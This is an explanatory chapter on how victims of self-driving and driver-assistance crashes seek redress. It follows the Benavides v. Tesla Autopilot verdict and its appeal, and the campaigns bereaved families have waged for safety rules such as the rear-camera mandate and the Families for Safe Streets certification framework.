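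On 25 March another Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin while children were boarding, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, had already written in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem. He expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so parents in Austin may have to wait until 2027 or 2028 to learn exactly why the cars kept passing the buses.

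## How crash victims and their families use the courts

The parents in Austin can only wait for investigators, because no car has hit their children. People injured by a self-driving car, and the families of those killed, can also sue the manufacturer. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records, have its engineers testify under oath and pay damages for a design decision. But companies often settle before a jury hears the evidence.

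### Why a bystander can sue

American courts once treated a claim over a faulty product largely as a matter between buyer and seller, which left out anyone who had not bought the product. They later developed strict liability, under which an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended strict product liability to bystanders. A faulty drive shaft had apparently sent a nearly new Rambler across the road into another car, whose occupants had never dealt with American Motors. The judges reasoned that bystanders deserved, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a product and choose a reputable maker. Ethicists make a similar argument for pedestrians, who have not consented to the risks of self-driving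 cars. Florida's supreme court also extended this protection to bystanders in 1976, in the case of a woman run over by a reversing road grader.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, stopped near Key Largo, Florida, to look at the stars. They were standing beside their Chevrolet Tahoe, parked off the road at a T-junction, as George McGee approached in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on.

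Beth Bloom, the federal judge in southern Florida who heard the resulting lawsuit, set out the largely undisputed facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Off the highway, Autopilot's cruise control is limited to 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. The car kept steering itself, and the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. About 66 seconds later, while McGee was reaching for a phone he had dropped, the car ran a stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

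The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and never braked. Autopilot switched itself off with only a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 45 metres away. According to Tesla's manual, its collision warning has a range of up to 525 feet (160 metres), which a car at 62 mph covers in nearly six seconds. McGee, who told the emergency operator "Oh my God, I wasn't looking," would have had a clear view for at least eleven seconds if he had looked up.

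Neima Benavides, Naibel's sister, sued Tesla on behalf of the estate on 22 April 2021, three days before Florida's two-year deadline for claims over a death. Any compensation for grief would go to Naibel's parents. Angulo sued in 2022 over his own injuries, but he could not claim for the loss of Naibel, his girlfriend, because Florida's wrongful-death law does not count unmarried partners as survivors. The plaintiffs sued McGee separately and settled with him.

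Most earlier Autopilot suits concerned people inside the Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes this as the first in which the victim was a third party. That mattered when Bloom decided which claims a jury could hear. She allowed claims of defective design and inadequate warnings to drivers, but dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do. Tesla had argued that it owed the couple no duty to make truthful statements about the car. The jury still heard some of Elon Musk's public statements as evidence.

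### The crash data

Before an American civil trial, in a stage called discovery, each side must answer the other's written questions, hand over relevant documents and let opposing lawyers question its staff under oath. This gives a family its best chance of learning why a company chose one design over another, if the records survive.

According to Electrek (2025), the Model S sent video and other data to Tesla's servers within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy, which left Tesla with the only copy. Tesla told the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida that it had searched for the file by the car's identifying numbers, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent it. An independent researcher eventually recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

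Electrek accuses Tesla of years of deception, but Tesla (2025) notes in a post-trial motion that Judge Bloom rejected the accusation that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and found that the plaintiffs suffered no prejudice. Even without bad faith, the family needed years and outside expertise to obtain a record that Tesla should have been able to produce in days.

Discovery can be slow in other cases too. CleanTechnica (2025) describes another Florida lawsuit over a death, in which a judge had ordered Tesla to produce test records in September and November 2023. Tesla delivered 123,000 pages of test documents, photos and videos in July 2025. That October the judge found that it had shown "deliberate disregard" for the orders and imposed sanctions. (Some coverage attributes these sanctions to the Benavides case, but the judge acted under Florida's state court rules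 and Benavides was in federal court.)

Records that a family obtains through a lawsuit do not always become public. Companies routinely ask judges to keep technical documents confidential, and papers that nobody uses at a hearing or trial may stay in lawyers' files.

### The case against Autopilot's design

The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked a limit on the roads where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

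Some of the evidence about where Autopilot should be used came from Tesla's own manual, which said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road was a two-lane rural road, mostly unlit, where pedestrians often walked, but Tesla let drivers switch Autopilot on there. After Joshua Brown's death in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond. But the plaintiffs' experts conceded that limiting Autopilot to certain roads would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator, and other drivers ran the same stop sign without Autopilot.

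McGee's record was the most damaging evidence on driver monitoring. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which Autopilot issues when a driver repeatedly ignores its warnings. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on using Autopilot. On the last trip he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla could cite this as proof that he was reckless. The plaintiffs could reply that the design let him keep using Autopilot on public roads without significant restriction, even though Tesla had recorded the misuse.

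NHTSA had concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading because it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control". Competitors mostly used words such as "assist". In a survey of 675 drivers in Germany commissioned by Tesla, 47 (about 7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings admitted that she had no study showing that the name confused users. McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job. But he had also believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car, which was a narrower mistake than thinking the car drove itself but more dangerous to anyone standing beside a parked car.

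Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash by ignoring the warnings, overriding the cruise control and looking away. It said no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and it cited tests of the most advanced 2019 models, none of which could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' other main expert, volunteered in his testimony that he drove a Model S and thought it the best car he had ever owned.

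That defence works best for the braking feature. It is weaker for the other two, because General Motors had been selling a Cadillac since 2017 whose hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Tesla pointed out that no car combined all three features, but the plaintiffs needed only one missing feature that would have made a difference.

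### How the jury divided the fault

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owed its share of each:

- Parents: 33% × $59 million = $19.47 million
- Angulo: 33% × $70 million = $23.1 million
- Punitive damages, against Tesla alone: $200 million
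- Total: $242.57 million

Courts award punitive damages to punish a defendant and deter others. Compensatory damages cover the plaintiffs' losses, and in Florida each party generally pays only its own share of them. McGee's 67 per cent came to about $86 million, far more than an ordinary driver could pay, so the division of fault matters even to a family that is sure the manufacturer was partly to blame. Each extra percentage point of fault the jury assigned to McGee reduced what Tesla owed the plaintiffs by $1.29 million.

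The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million about six weeks before the trial, and Tesla refused. If Tesla had accepted, it would have saved about $180 million, and the public would probably not have seen the evidence. Families in most such cases must also choose between a settlement and a trial. A settlement guarantees them money years earlier, which people with medical bills may need, but the public learns more from a trial.

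Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) called the verdict a major vindication of the plaintiffs' theory and a warning that "blame the driver" might not persuade juries. That strategy had worked before. Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023) noted that Tesla won two trials in California that year. Jurors may find it easier to blame a driver who is suing over his own crash than to tell a bystander's family that only the driver was at fault.

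### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She said the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

On 9 July 2026, several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other associations argue that the verdict would act as an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs claimed only that a car with Autopilot needs the three features, not that every car does, so on this reasoning Tesla would have been safer from lawsuits if it had sold no driver assistance. The groups add that juries judge old designs with hindsight, and that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false stops and rear-end crashes.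 One of the four associations represents home, car and business insurers, which have some reason to favour safer cars but also pay when courts expand liability.

The concern about false stops is legitimate, since any braking threshold trades one group's risk against another's. The hindsight argument is less convincing for roads and driver monitoring, because the NTSB made recommendations on both in 2017, two years before the crash. The verdict also doesn't necessarily push a company to abandon driver assistance, since it could keep the feature and limit it to the roads its own manual recommends.

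The groups also rely on a legal test of whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. They say no buyer in 2019 would have expected Autopilot to restrict itself. That may be true, but it leaves out bystanders, who have no expectations about the product and might well want a limit that its buyer would resent. Florida courts also apply a second test, based on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Harm to bystanders fits more naturally into that test.

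The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law centre that promotes free enterprise, confined its brief to punitive damages. Florida allows them only for conduct close to criminal manslaughter, and the foundation argues that Tesla met industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was less to blame than McGee. The brief relies heavily on a February 2025 decision about Jeremy Banner, a Tesla driver who died in Florida in 2019. Judge Kuntz (2025), writing for a state appeals court, held that Banner's estate had not shown the degree of negligence that punitive damages require. A trial judge had earlier found "reasonable evidence" that Musk and other managers knew Autopilot was defective. Bloom treated Banner's case as different because it concerned permission to bring a claim rather than evidence from a full trial.

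Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, joined by his counterparts in Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the $243 million verdict against Tesla over an Autopilot crash, or at least reduce the punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that about three weeks earlier his fundraising committee had accepted $25,000 from a political committee tied to a firm that lobbies for Tesla. The journalist who first reported the donation said there was no proof it was connected with Tesla, since the firm has many clients. A bill to limit manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems died in a Florida senate committee in March, but its sponsor can introduce it again. A company that loses in court can ask legislators to change the law for future cases, and few grieving families have the money or time to oppose such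 changes.

Much of the money depends on how the judges read Florida's limit on punitive damages, generally three times compensation. Bloom applied the limit to the full $129 million in losses, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters would apply it to the company's $42.57 million share. They point out that under Bloom's reading, a company 1 per cent responsible for $1 million in losses would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. They also argue that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to one dollar for each dollar of compensation.

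| If the appeals court... | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds the judgment | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Limits punishment to three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Limits punishment to the amount of Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| Strikes out punitive damages | $42.57m | None | $42.57m |
| Also accepts Tesla's lower figure for the losses | About $23m | None | About $23m |

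The judges could also order a new trial or decide that Tesla owes nothing. If they leave the compensation alone and don't strike out the punitive damages, the $60 million offer would have saved Tesla money. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, more than seven years after the crash.

### Settlements and a new suit in 2026

Tesla ended two other cases in 2026 without a trial, including a suit over a pedestrian's death in Arizona that it settled in June. In November 2023, Johna Story, 71, got out of her car to help at the scene of a crash, and a Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit her while the sun was low. Like Benavides Leon, she was outside the Tesla and had no say in whether its driver trusted the software.

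The September settlement concerned people inside a Tesla. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, 31, died in California in February 2023 when his Model S, traveling at about 70 mph with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine that was blocking the road. His brother Caleb was badly hurt. Judge Vince Chhabria had dismissed the claim that Tesla concealed defects but let claims of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed. He also found the name "Autopilot" misleading. The terms are confidential.

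The two rulings on Tesla's statements show a gap in the law. Mendoza's family could use California's consumer protection law to challenge the advertising, but Benavides Leon's family lost their negligent misrepresentation claim before trial, even though a misleading product name can endanger bystanders as well as customers.

In Texas, the Avila family is suing Tesla after a Model 3 crashed into a home and killed a 76-year-old grandmother, who had no say in the driver's use of Autopilot. The case may be hard to win. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee had pressed his accelerator no more than 20 per cent of the way, and Autopilot was still steering. The Avilas' lawyers would have to persuade a jury that the car's design contributed to the crash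 even though the driver was demanding full power. They might argue that the car should refuse to accelerate into an obstacle it can detect.

Families with weaker cases may never find a lawyer. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award, often a third or more, and pay for experts themselves in the meantime, so they favour cases over deaths with large provable losses and strong evidence against the company. A family with a modest claim is much less likely to reach discovery against a manufacturer that can afford a long lawsuit. In the Benavides case, Tesla's post-trial motion ran to 71 pages, and its signers included Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general.

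### Whether the lawsuits changed the cars

Tesla has changed several features that the plaintiffs criticised, but it is hard to show that lawsuits caused the changes. It began using the cabin camera to detect inattentive drivers in May 2021, a month after the Benavides suit. The timing is weak evidence that the suit prompted the change, because safety investigators had been asking for better monitoring since 2017 and Tesla was widely criticised over other crashes that spring.

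The clearest change came in December 2023, some 20 months before the verdict, when Tesla issued a recall after an NHTSA investigation. The recall strengthened the warnings and suspended Autopilot use for drivers who repeatedly misused it. Cummings thought it would "probably" have prevented the Key Largo crash by keeping McGee from using the system that day. But the recall did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, and NHTSA counted 20 crashes after it and opened another investigation into whether it had been enough. When Tesla stopped using the Autopilot name in its California marketing in early 2026, the immediate pressure came from the state's motor vehicle department.

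The crash that killed Story was one of four that led NHTSA to investigate in October 2024 how Full Self-Driving handles glare, fog and dust. The regulator has since escalated that investigation, which covers 3.2 million vehicles and could end in a recall. As far as outsiders can tell, her family's settlement required no public change to the software.

Lawsuits could still affect design through their cost to manufacturers. The Benavides judgment is less than one day of Tesla's revenue, but the company faces up to $14.5 billion in claims over its driving systems, by Electrek's count. Each case that reaches discovery also adds to the records that later plaintiffs know to request. Outsiders will rarely be able to prove that lawsuits led to a design change, because manufacturers have an incentive to present safety improvements as their own idea.

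Liability can also encourage the wrong change. A company worried about lawsuits can add another warning screen for the driver to accept, which costs almost nothing and strengthens its defence. Benavides Leon, who was standing outside the car, would not have seen such a warning.

### What families are owed besides money

Compensation can pay for care and replace an income, but a parent may also want to know why the car did not brake and to hear someone responsible admit that it should have. The law is poor at providing either. In Florida, a company's expression of sympathy after an accident can't be used against it in court, but an admission of fault can. Lawyers therefore tend to advise companies against making the admission that a family most wants to hear. "From day one, Tesla has refused to accept responsibility," the plaintiffs' lawyer, Adam Boumel, said after the February ruling.

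In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that people who suffer a serious wrong look for someone who deserves the blame, but when a machine acting on its own causes the harm, there may be no such person. The machine cannot deserve punishment, and its makers may not either if they neither intended the harm nor could have foreseen it. Danaher worried that people would then punish scapegoats or lose trust in the law, though he also saw an opportunity to rely less on retribution.

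Driverless cars come closest to the situation he had in mind. When a driver-assistance system is involved, there is always a person to blame, and that person may get too much of the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples to protect its occupants, because the operator nearest an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it. Rafaela Vasquez is an obvious candidate, since prosecutors charged her over Elaine Herzberg's death but nobody at Uber.

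McGee fits the description only partly, and it would be wrong to treat him as a victim of Autopilot. He was speeding, had repeatedly defeated the strikeouts and admitted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. But a driver's attention drifts when a system steers competently for weeks, as the NTSB's chairman had acknowledged, and Tesla chose how to respond when that happened. The jury held McGee mainly responsible for the crash and Tesla partly responsible because of Autopilot's design.

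The dispute over punitive damages is partly about Danaher's gap. The Washington Legal Foundation stresses that strict liability requires no fault while punishment requires grievous fault, and says the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. If the appeals court agrees and removes the punitive damages, Tesla would still have to pay for a defective design, but no legal judgment would remain that it had acted blameworthily. Danaher's argument would support that result if the harm had been unforeseeable, but it is harder to apply to a company that had recorded 23 strikeouts and received the NTSB's recommendations.

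When a court punishes a company, it still does not identify a person who will answer for the decision. Engineers may testify under oath, but only as witnesses for one side, answering questions meant to win a case. Families who settle usually lose even that testimony. Some families want a compensation fund, which would pay sooner and spare them years of litigation. But unless its rules also required a public explanation, families would give up their chance to question the people who designed the car.

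## How bereaved families campaign for safety rules

Lawsuits begin after someone has died, and they can be settled without any change to the cars. Some bereaved families have therefore also lobbied legislators and regulators for rules that bind every manufacturer. One of their clearest successes in the United States concerned rear-view cameras, which are much simpler than self-driving systems.

### The rear-camera rule

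One night in 2002, Greg Gulbransen, a doctor in New York state, checked on his two sons in their rooms and went out to move his SUV. He didn't know that Cameron, who was two, had come outside. As he reversed, he "felt a little bump", he told Newsday, and then saw his son's body in the headlights. Cameron was too small to appear in any of the mirrors. According to Public Citizen's *Eliminating cars' blind spots to save lives*, vehicles had a blind area of about 10 to 40 feet (3 to 12 metres) behind them.

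Gulbransen's congressman, Peter King, introduced a bill in Cameron's name in 2003, but it stalled in committee, and another attempt failed in 2005. According to the Houston Chronicle's *Over in an instant* (2013), Gulbransen and his wife kept travelling to Washington to speak at press conferences with other parents who had accidentally killed their own children. *Rear Visibility Standard*, a chronology by the campaign group KidsAndCars.org, lists 15 press releases in the three years to April 2008. Because these parents had been driving, it was hard to dismiss them as people looking for a stranger to blame.

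Legislators brokered a compromise between carmakers and safety groups in 2007, and President George W. Bush signed the Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act on 28 February 2008. The LI Herald's *Backup cameras required nationwide* includes a complaint that carmakers had resisted because they made more money selling cameras as an option. Their trade group's spokesman replied that they had supported the law but thought consumers should choose which options to buy. Leaving that choice to the buyer gives no say to other people at risk, such as a neighbour's toddler.

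The law gave the Department of Transportation three years to write a rule. The department published a proposal in December 2010 and sent a final draft to the White House budget office in November 2011, where it stayed for 19 months. In June 2013 the department withdrew the draft and moved the deadline to January 2015. That September Public Citizen sued on behalf of Gulbransen, three consumer and safety groups, and Susan Auriemma, who had injured her three-year-old daughter while reversing. The department issued the rule on 31 March 2014, the day before an appeals court was due to hear the case. Carmakers had until May 2018 to comply fully, more than 15 years after Cameron's death.

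Public Citizen says that, by the department's own estimates, the delay allowed between 237 and 280 preventable deaths, but that figure is probably too high. In its final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), NHTSA expected cameras to save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle had one, in about 2054. Over their lifetime, one year's new cars save roughly as many lives as a fully equipped fleet saves in a year, so three years of delay would have led to at most about 175 to 205 deaths. Carmakers were also fitting cameras voluntarily. NHTSA expected 73 per cent of new vehicles to have them by 2018 without the rule, so the rule would prevent only 13 to 15 deaths a year, or about 40 to 45 over three years. Fewer new cars had cameras in 2011 than in 2018, so the number of deaths caused by the delay is probably between these two estimates.

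Campaigners' forecasts were optimistic too. Representative Jan Schakowsky, the bill's lead sponsor, wrote in HuffPost that the rule would save two lives a week, or about 104 a year.

NHTSA estimated that equipping the remaining vehicles would cost $546 million to $620 million a year, more than the $265 million to $396 million it would bring in benefits, but argued that some benefits were hard to value in money. Children under five made up 31 per cent of those killed by reversing vehicles, and people of 70 or over another 26 per cent. Many victims were too young to understand the danger, so the agency doubted that publicity or beeping alarms would protect them. It also admitted that it could not tell how many carmakers had fitted cameras because they expected the rule. Given its estimates, NHTSA might well have dropped the idea if Congress had not ordered it to act, which Congress did largely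 because of the families.

Reversing vehicles have injured fewer children since the rule took full effect, as the families had hoped. Researchers at UTHealth Houston counted an average of 7.2 children a year hurt this way before the requirement and about 2.7 a year afterwards, according to Audacy's *New research proves the lifesaving potential of backup cameras on cars*. Jeannette Joly, a surgeon in training, presented the work at a meeting of the American Academy of Pediatrics (2025). The numbers are small, and the drop of more than 60 per cent is about twice the 28 to 33 per cent that NHTSA's tests suggested cameras would prevent, so something else probably contributed.

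The Gulbransens had an advantage that campaigners on self-driving cars lack, because an inspector can check in a minute whether a driver can see a zone 10 feet by 20 feet behind the bumper. There is no similarly quick way to check how safely software drives.

### A framework from Families for Safe Streets

People whose relatives had been killed or seriously injured in traffic crashes founded Families for Safe Streets, a national organisation, in 2014. It has campaigned successfully in ten states for programmes that fit speed-limiting technology to dangerous drivers' cars. Cincinnati's petitioners had asked for something similar on every car about a century earlier. On 24 June 2026 the organisation released *Safety First, Always*, a 75-page policy for automated vehicles.

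Members of Families for Safe Streets worked on the safety agenda in a task force. Outside contributors included Phil Koopman, the legal scholar Matt Wansley and Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on automated driving. Speakers at the launch included Rudy Faust, a crash survivor who helps lead the group's policy committee (Families for Safe Streets, 2026). The group's announcement, *Families Impacted by Traffic Crashes Set the AV Safety Agenda* (2026), declared that "Victims' families are setting the tech agenda" and rejected the American practice of letting manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

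The centre of the policy is the Gain and Guard Rule, which a company would have to meet before full commercial deployment:

- **Gain:** the cars must cut the rates of deaths, injuries and crashes at least tenfold compared with human drivers, averaged across all their operating domains according to how much they drive in each.
- **Guard:** the cars must not raise any of those rates in any single operating domain.

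The group wanted both Gain and Guard because self-driving cars could reduce total injuries and still cause more of them near schools. Suppose that human drivers would injure 95 people on ordinary streets and 5 near schools, while a company's cars would injure 1 person on ordinary streets and 9 near schools over the same miles. The cars would satisfy Gain, with 10 injuries in total against 100, but Guard would stop them because they are nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers around children.

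The example also shows that Guard matters in small domains, such as a school zone at drop-off time or a wet night downtown, where data are scarcest. If a fleet causes no more than a tenth of the human total, it can do worse than human drivers only in a domain that accounts for less than a tenth of that total.

Domains are also defined by conditions rather than by groups of people, so automated cars can pass Guard while injuring more people in one group. Suppose human drivers in some district would injure 10 car occupants and 2 pedestrians, and automated cars injure 5 occupants and 6 pedestrians. The total falls from 12 to 11, so the cars pass Guard there even though they injure three times as many pedestrians. The EU expert group's demand that no category of road user face more risk than before would rule this out. Miller reads Guard as protecting groups such as wheelchair users, but the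 published wording refers only to rates within a domain.

### Certification in stages

A company would move through five stages, from simulation to full deployment, and regulators would decide when it could advance. Cars that fell short of the tenfold standard could still carry people in supervised pilots. Miller's review, *Ten Times Safer* (Changing Lanes, 2026), gives two example thresholds for these pilots: twice and four times as safe as human drivers.

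Regulators want to know how well the software drives alone, but if a safety monitor prevents a crash, the record shows how well the person and the software drive together. Although companies can simulate what the car would have done without the intervention, regulators then have to rely on the companies' own simulations.

Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, defends this approach in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* by comparing cars with airliners. Commercial aviation is up to 1,000 times safer per passenger-mile than driving, which Conner attributes to independent certification before aircraft carry passengers, mandatory incident reports, and investigations whose findings inform later designs. Conner wants the tenfold minimum to eventually rise to a hundredfold.

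The comparison with aviation is somewhat unfair to cars, because airliners fly in controlled airspace with two trained pilots and no pedestrians, and a long flight spreads the risk of one take-off and one landing over thousands of miles. The comparison is more useful as an argument about method, because aviation authorities look for faults before those faults kill anyone, which would be possible for cars too.

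### Rules for lawbreaking and detection

"The Lawful AV", one part of the framework, would let regulators act when cars persistently break traffic laws, even if nobody gets hurt. Once violations passed set thresholds, a regulator would review, then suspend, and finally revoke the company's authorisation. Conner's examples of such violations are passing stopped school buses and blocking crosswalks.

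Waymo's violations in Austin would have been an obvious case for such a rule. Texas officials had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses, and they would not have had to wait for a child to be hit, or for a federal investigation, before the company's permission was at risk. But the thresholds would be difficult to set. A human driver who illegally passed 19 school buses would lose his licence, whereas 19 violations among a thousand human drivers would not be surprising. Waymo's fleet is more like the single driver, since the same software drives every car and can repeat the same mistake in all of them. But the fleet also drives far more miles than any one person, so a fair threshold would have to allow for distance.

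The group would also require detection parity for certification. This would be far easier to enforce than Guard because regulators could test it with dummies on a closed course and with recorded images, without waiting for anyone to be injured.

Parity in detection rates would be a poor standard on its own. A car that misses 4 per cent of adults and 4 per cent of children would pass, while one that misses 1 per cent of adults and 2 per cent of children would fail, even though every pedestrian is safer in front of the second car. Setting a minimum detection rate for each group, alongside parity, would solve this. Miller was surprised that the framework does not require several types of sensor to protect vulnerable road users, and mentions them only as a backup in case one fails. A sensor rule would be simple to check, but it would dictate a design, and a company that met the detection standard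 with cameras alone could reasonably object.

### A fund for victims

Families who have spent years in court want injured people to be paid sooner. Under the proposal, a victim would receive automatic compensation up to a set threshold without having to prove fault or work out whether the carmaker, the software company or a parts supplier was responsible. The industry would pay through a shared fund, and the companies would later settle who owed what. Victims could claim more than the threshold, but the companies could dispute the excess.

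Conner proposes that companies contribute in proportion to market share. Miller objects that the safest company would then pay for crashes caused by the least safe. Suppose company A drives 90 million miles and causes $20 million of harm, while company B drives 10 million miles and causes $30 million. If they split the $50 million by distance, A pays $45 million and B pays $5 million, so B has little financial reason to improve. The framework also suggests that contributions should reflect claims history, but Miller thinks it gives that history too little weight.

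The group says the fund is modelled on aviation and maritime law. Miller points out that each airline carries its own liability, backed by compulsory insurance, and that the American nuclear industry's shared pool is a closer match. Nuclear operators are few, similar to one another and heavily inspected, unlike companies making self-driving cars. Miller would prefer the airline model, which would still pay victims without proof of fault and would make each company pay for its own crashes.

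The framework addresses families' need for an explanation separately from the fund, through mandatory data reports and independent investigation of serious incidents. A legislature that adopted only the fund would not address that need.

### How many miles would prove it

A regulator who adopted Gain and Guard would have to decide how many miles count as proof, given how rare deaths are.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out the mathematics in 2016 for RAND, a US research institute. If a car causes r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without any is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−r × n) when r is tiny. To be 95 per cent confident, a statistician finds the death rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that happens when r × n = 3, so:

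upper bound on the death rate = 3/n

The US had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives an estimate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. One death per 100 million miles is therefore a fair round figure. Because the rate is falling, regulators would have to say which year's human drivers the cars must beat. For each kind of event, the table gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without one. The pedestrian row uses the human benchmark Waymo publishes for its own cities.

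| Event | Human benchmark | To show "no worse" | To show "ten times safer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million miles | 3 billion miles |
| Injury | 0.75 per million miles | 4 million miles | 40 million miles |
| Crash injuring a pedestrian | 1 per 2.9 million miles | 9 million miles | 87 million miles |

Under Guard, the "no worse" distances apply to each operating domain separately. Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles across all its cities would fall slightly short of showing that its cars were no worse than human drivers overall, let alone in Phoenix at night. If all of California were one domain, Waymo would need a little over two years to drive 300 million miles there at its pace in the third quarter of 2026, and more than 22 years to drive 3 billion.

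Showing that a car is "no worse" than human drivers takes 300 million miles if there are no deaths, about 474 million if there is one, and about 630 million if there are two. A car exactly ten times safer than human drivers would average three deaths in 3 billion miles, so it would have only a one-in-twenty chance of driving that far without one. To be likely to pass, a car would have to be much safer than the rule requires.

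Fleets are much larger now than in 2016, when Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. But in December 2025 Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, told colleagues on a mailing list that nothing about the questions or calculations was out of date, and that other statistical methods would give similar answers (Ladkin, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*).

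Bad luck can also make a safe car look dangerous in a small domain. Suppose a company's cars are ten times safer than human drivers everywhere, and regulators divide its territory into 50 domains of 10 million miles each. Human drivers would cause an average of one death per ten domains and the company's cars one per hundred, so there is a 39 per cent chance that the company's cars cause at least one death across all 50. In the domain where that happened, the observed death rate would be ten times the human rate, and a regulator who applied Guard literally would have to fail the company. Miller warns of this outcome and of the opposite one, in which regulators get used to dismissing deaths in small domains as chance.

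### Miller's repair

Miller discloses that he contributed time and expertise to the framework, is named in its acknowledgements and endorsed it on the group's website. He supports the rule and criticises it because he wants regulators to be able to use it. He would judge each domain on injuries, crashes, insurance claims and illegal behaviour instead of deaths, because those events happen often enough to measure. He would also have the states agree in advance on one list of domains, with a minimum number of miles before a domain's record is treated as meaningful.

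This works well in a domain of moderate size. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would injure about 7.5 people. If regulators fail any company whose cars injure eight or more, cars ten times safer than human drivers have about a one-in-a-million chance of failing by bad luck, while cars twice as dangerous would fail 98 per cent of the time.

It works less well as the domains get smaller. If a company drives only 500,000 miles on wet nights, human drivers would injure fewer than one person in that distance, so regulators learn almost nothing from counting the injuries the cars cause. Under Miller's minimum number of miles, regulators could not judge such a domain, and Guard exists largely for such domains. Close calls and traffic violations would then be the only evidence plentiful enough to use, which strengthens the case for making companies report them.

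Injury rates may also not predict deaths well. A fault like the one in Uber's software, which never recognised a woman pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, could cause no minor injuries for millions of miles and then kill someone. Track tests with unusual pedestrians would reveal that kind of fault sooner than crash statistics would.

Miller suggests that the group may have left Guard vague on purpose, since nobody can expect bereaved people to set an acceptable number of deaths for each neighbourhood. He sympathises, but argues that a target protects no one if it can't be measured.

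Miller is too generous in saying that at least one company has already achieved Gain, which requires a tenfold cut, or 90 per cent fewer, in both injuries and deaths. The figures he quotes for Waymo are 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but only 82 per cent fewer injury crashes of any kind. Much of the shortfall comes from human drivers hitting its cars from behind. A regulator would have to decide whether to count those crashes against Waymo, and that decision might determine whether the industry's safest company meets the rule.

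### The people who die while regulators wait

A rule that keeps self-driving cars off the road until they are ten times safer also leaves more people exposed to human drivers. The people who will die because of the delay remain statistical victims, since nobody can identify them even afterwards. A family whose daughter is killed by a drunk driver in 2028 cannot know whether a robotaxi would have been on that road instead.

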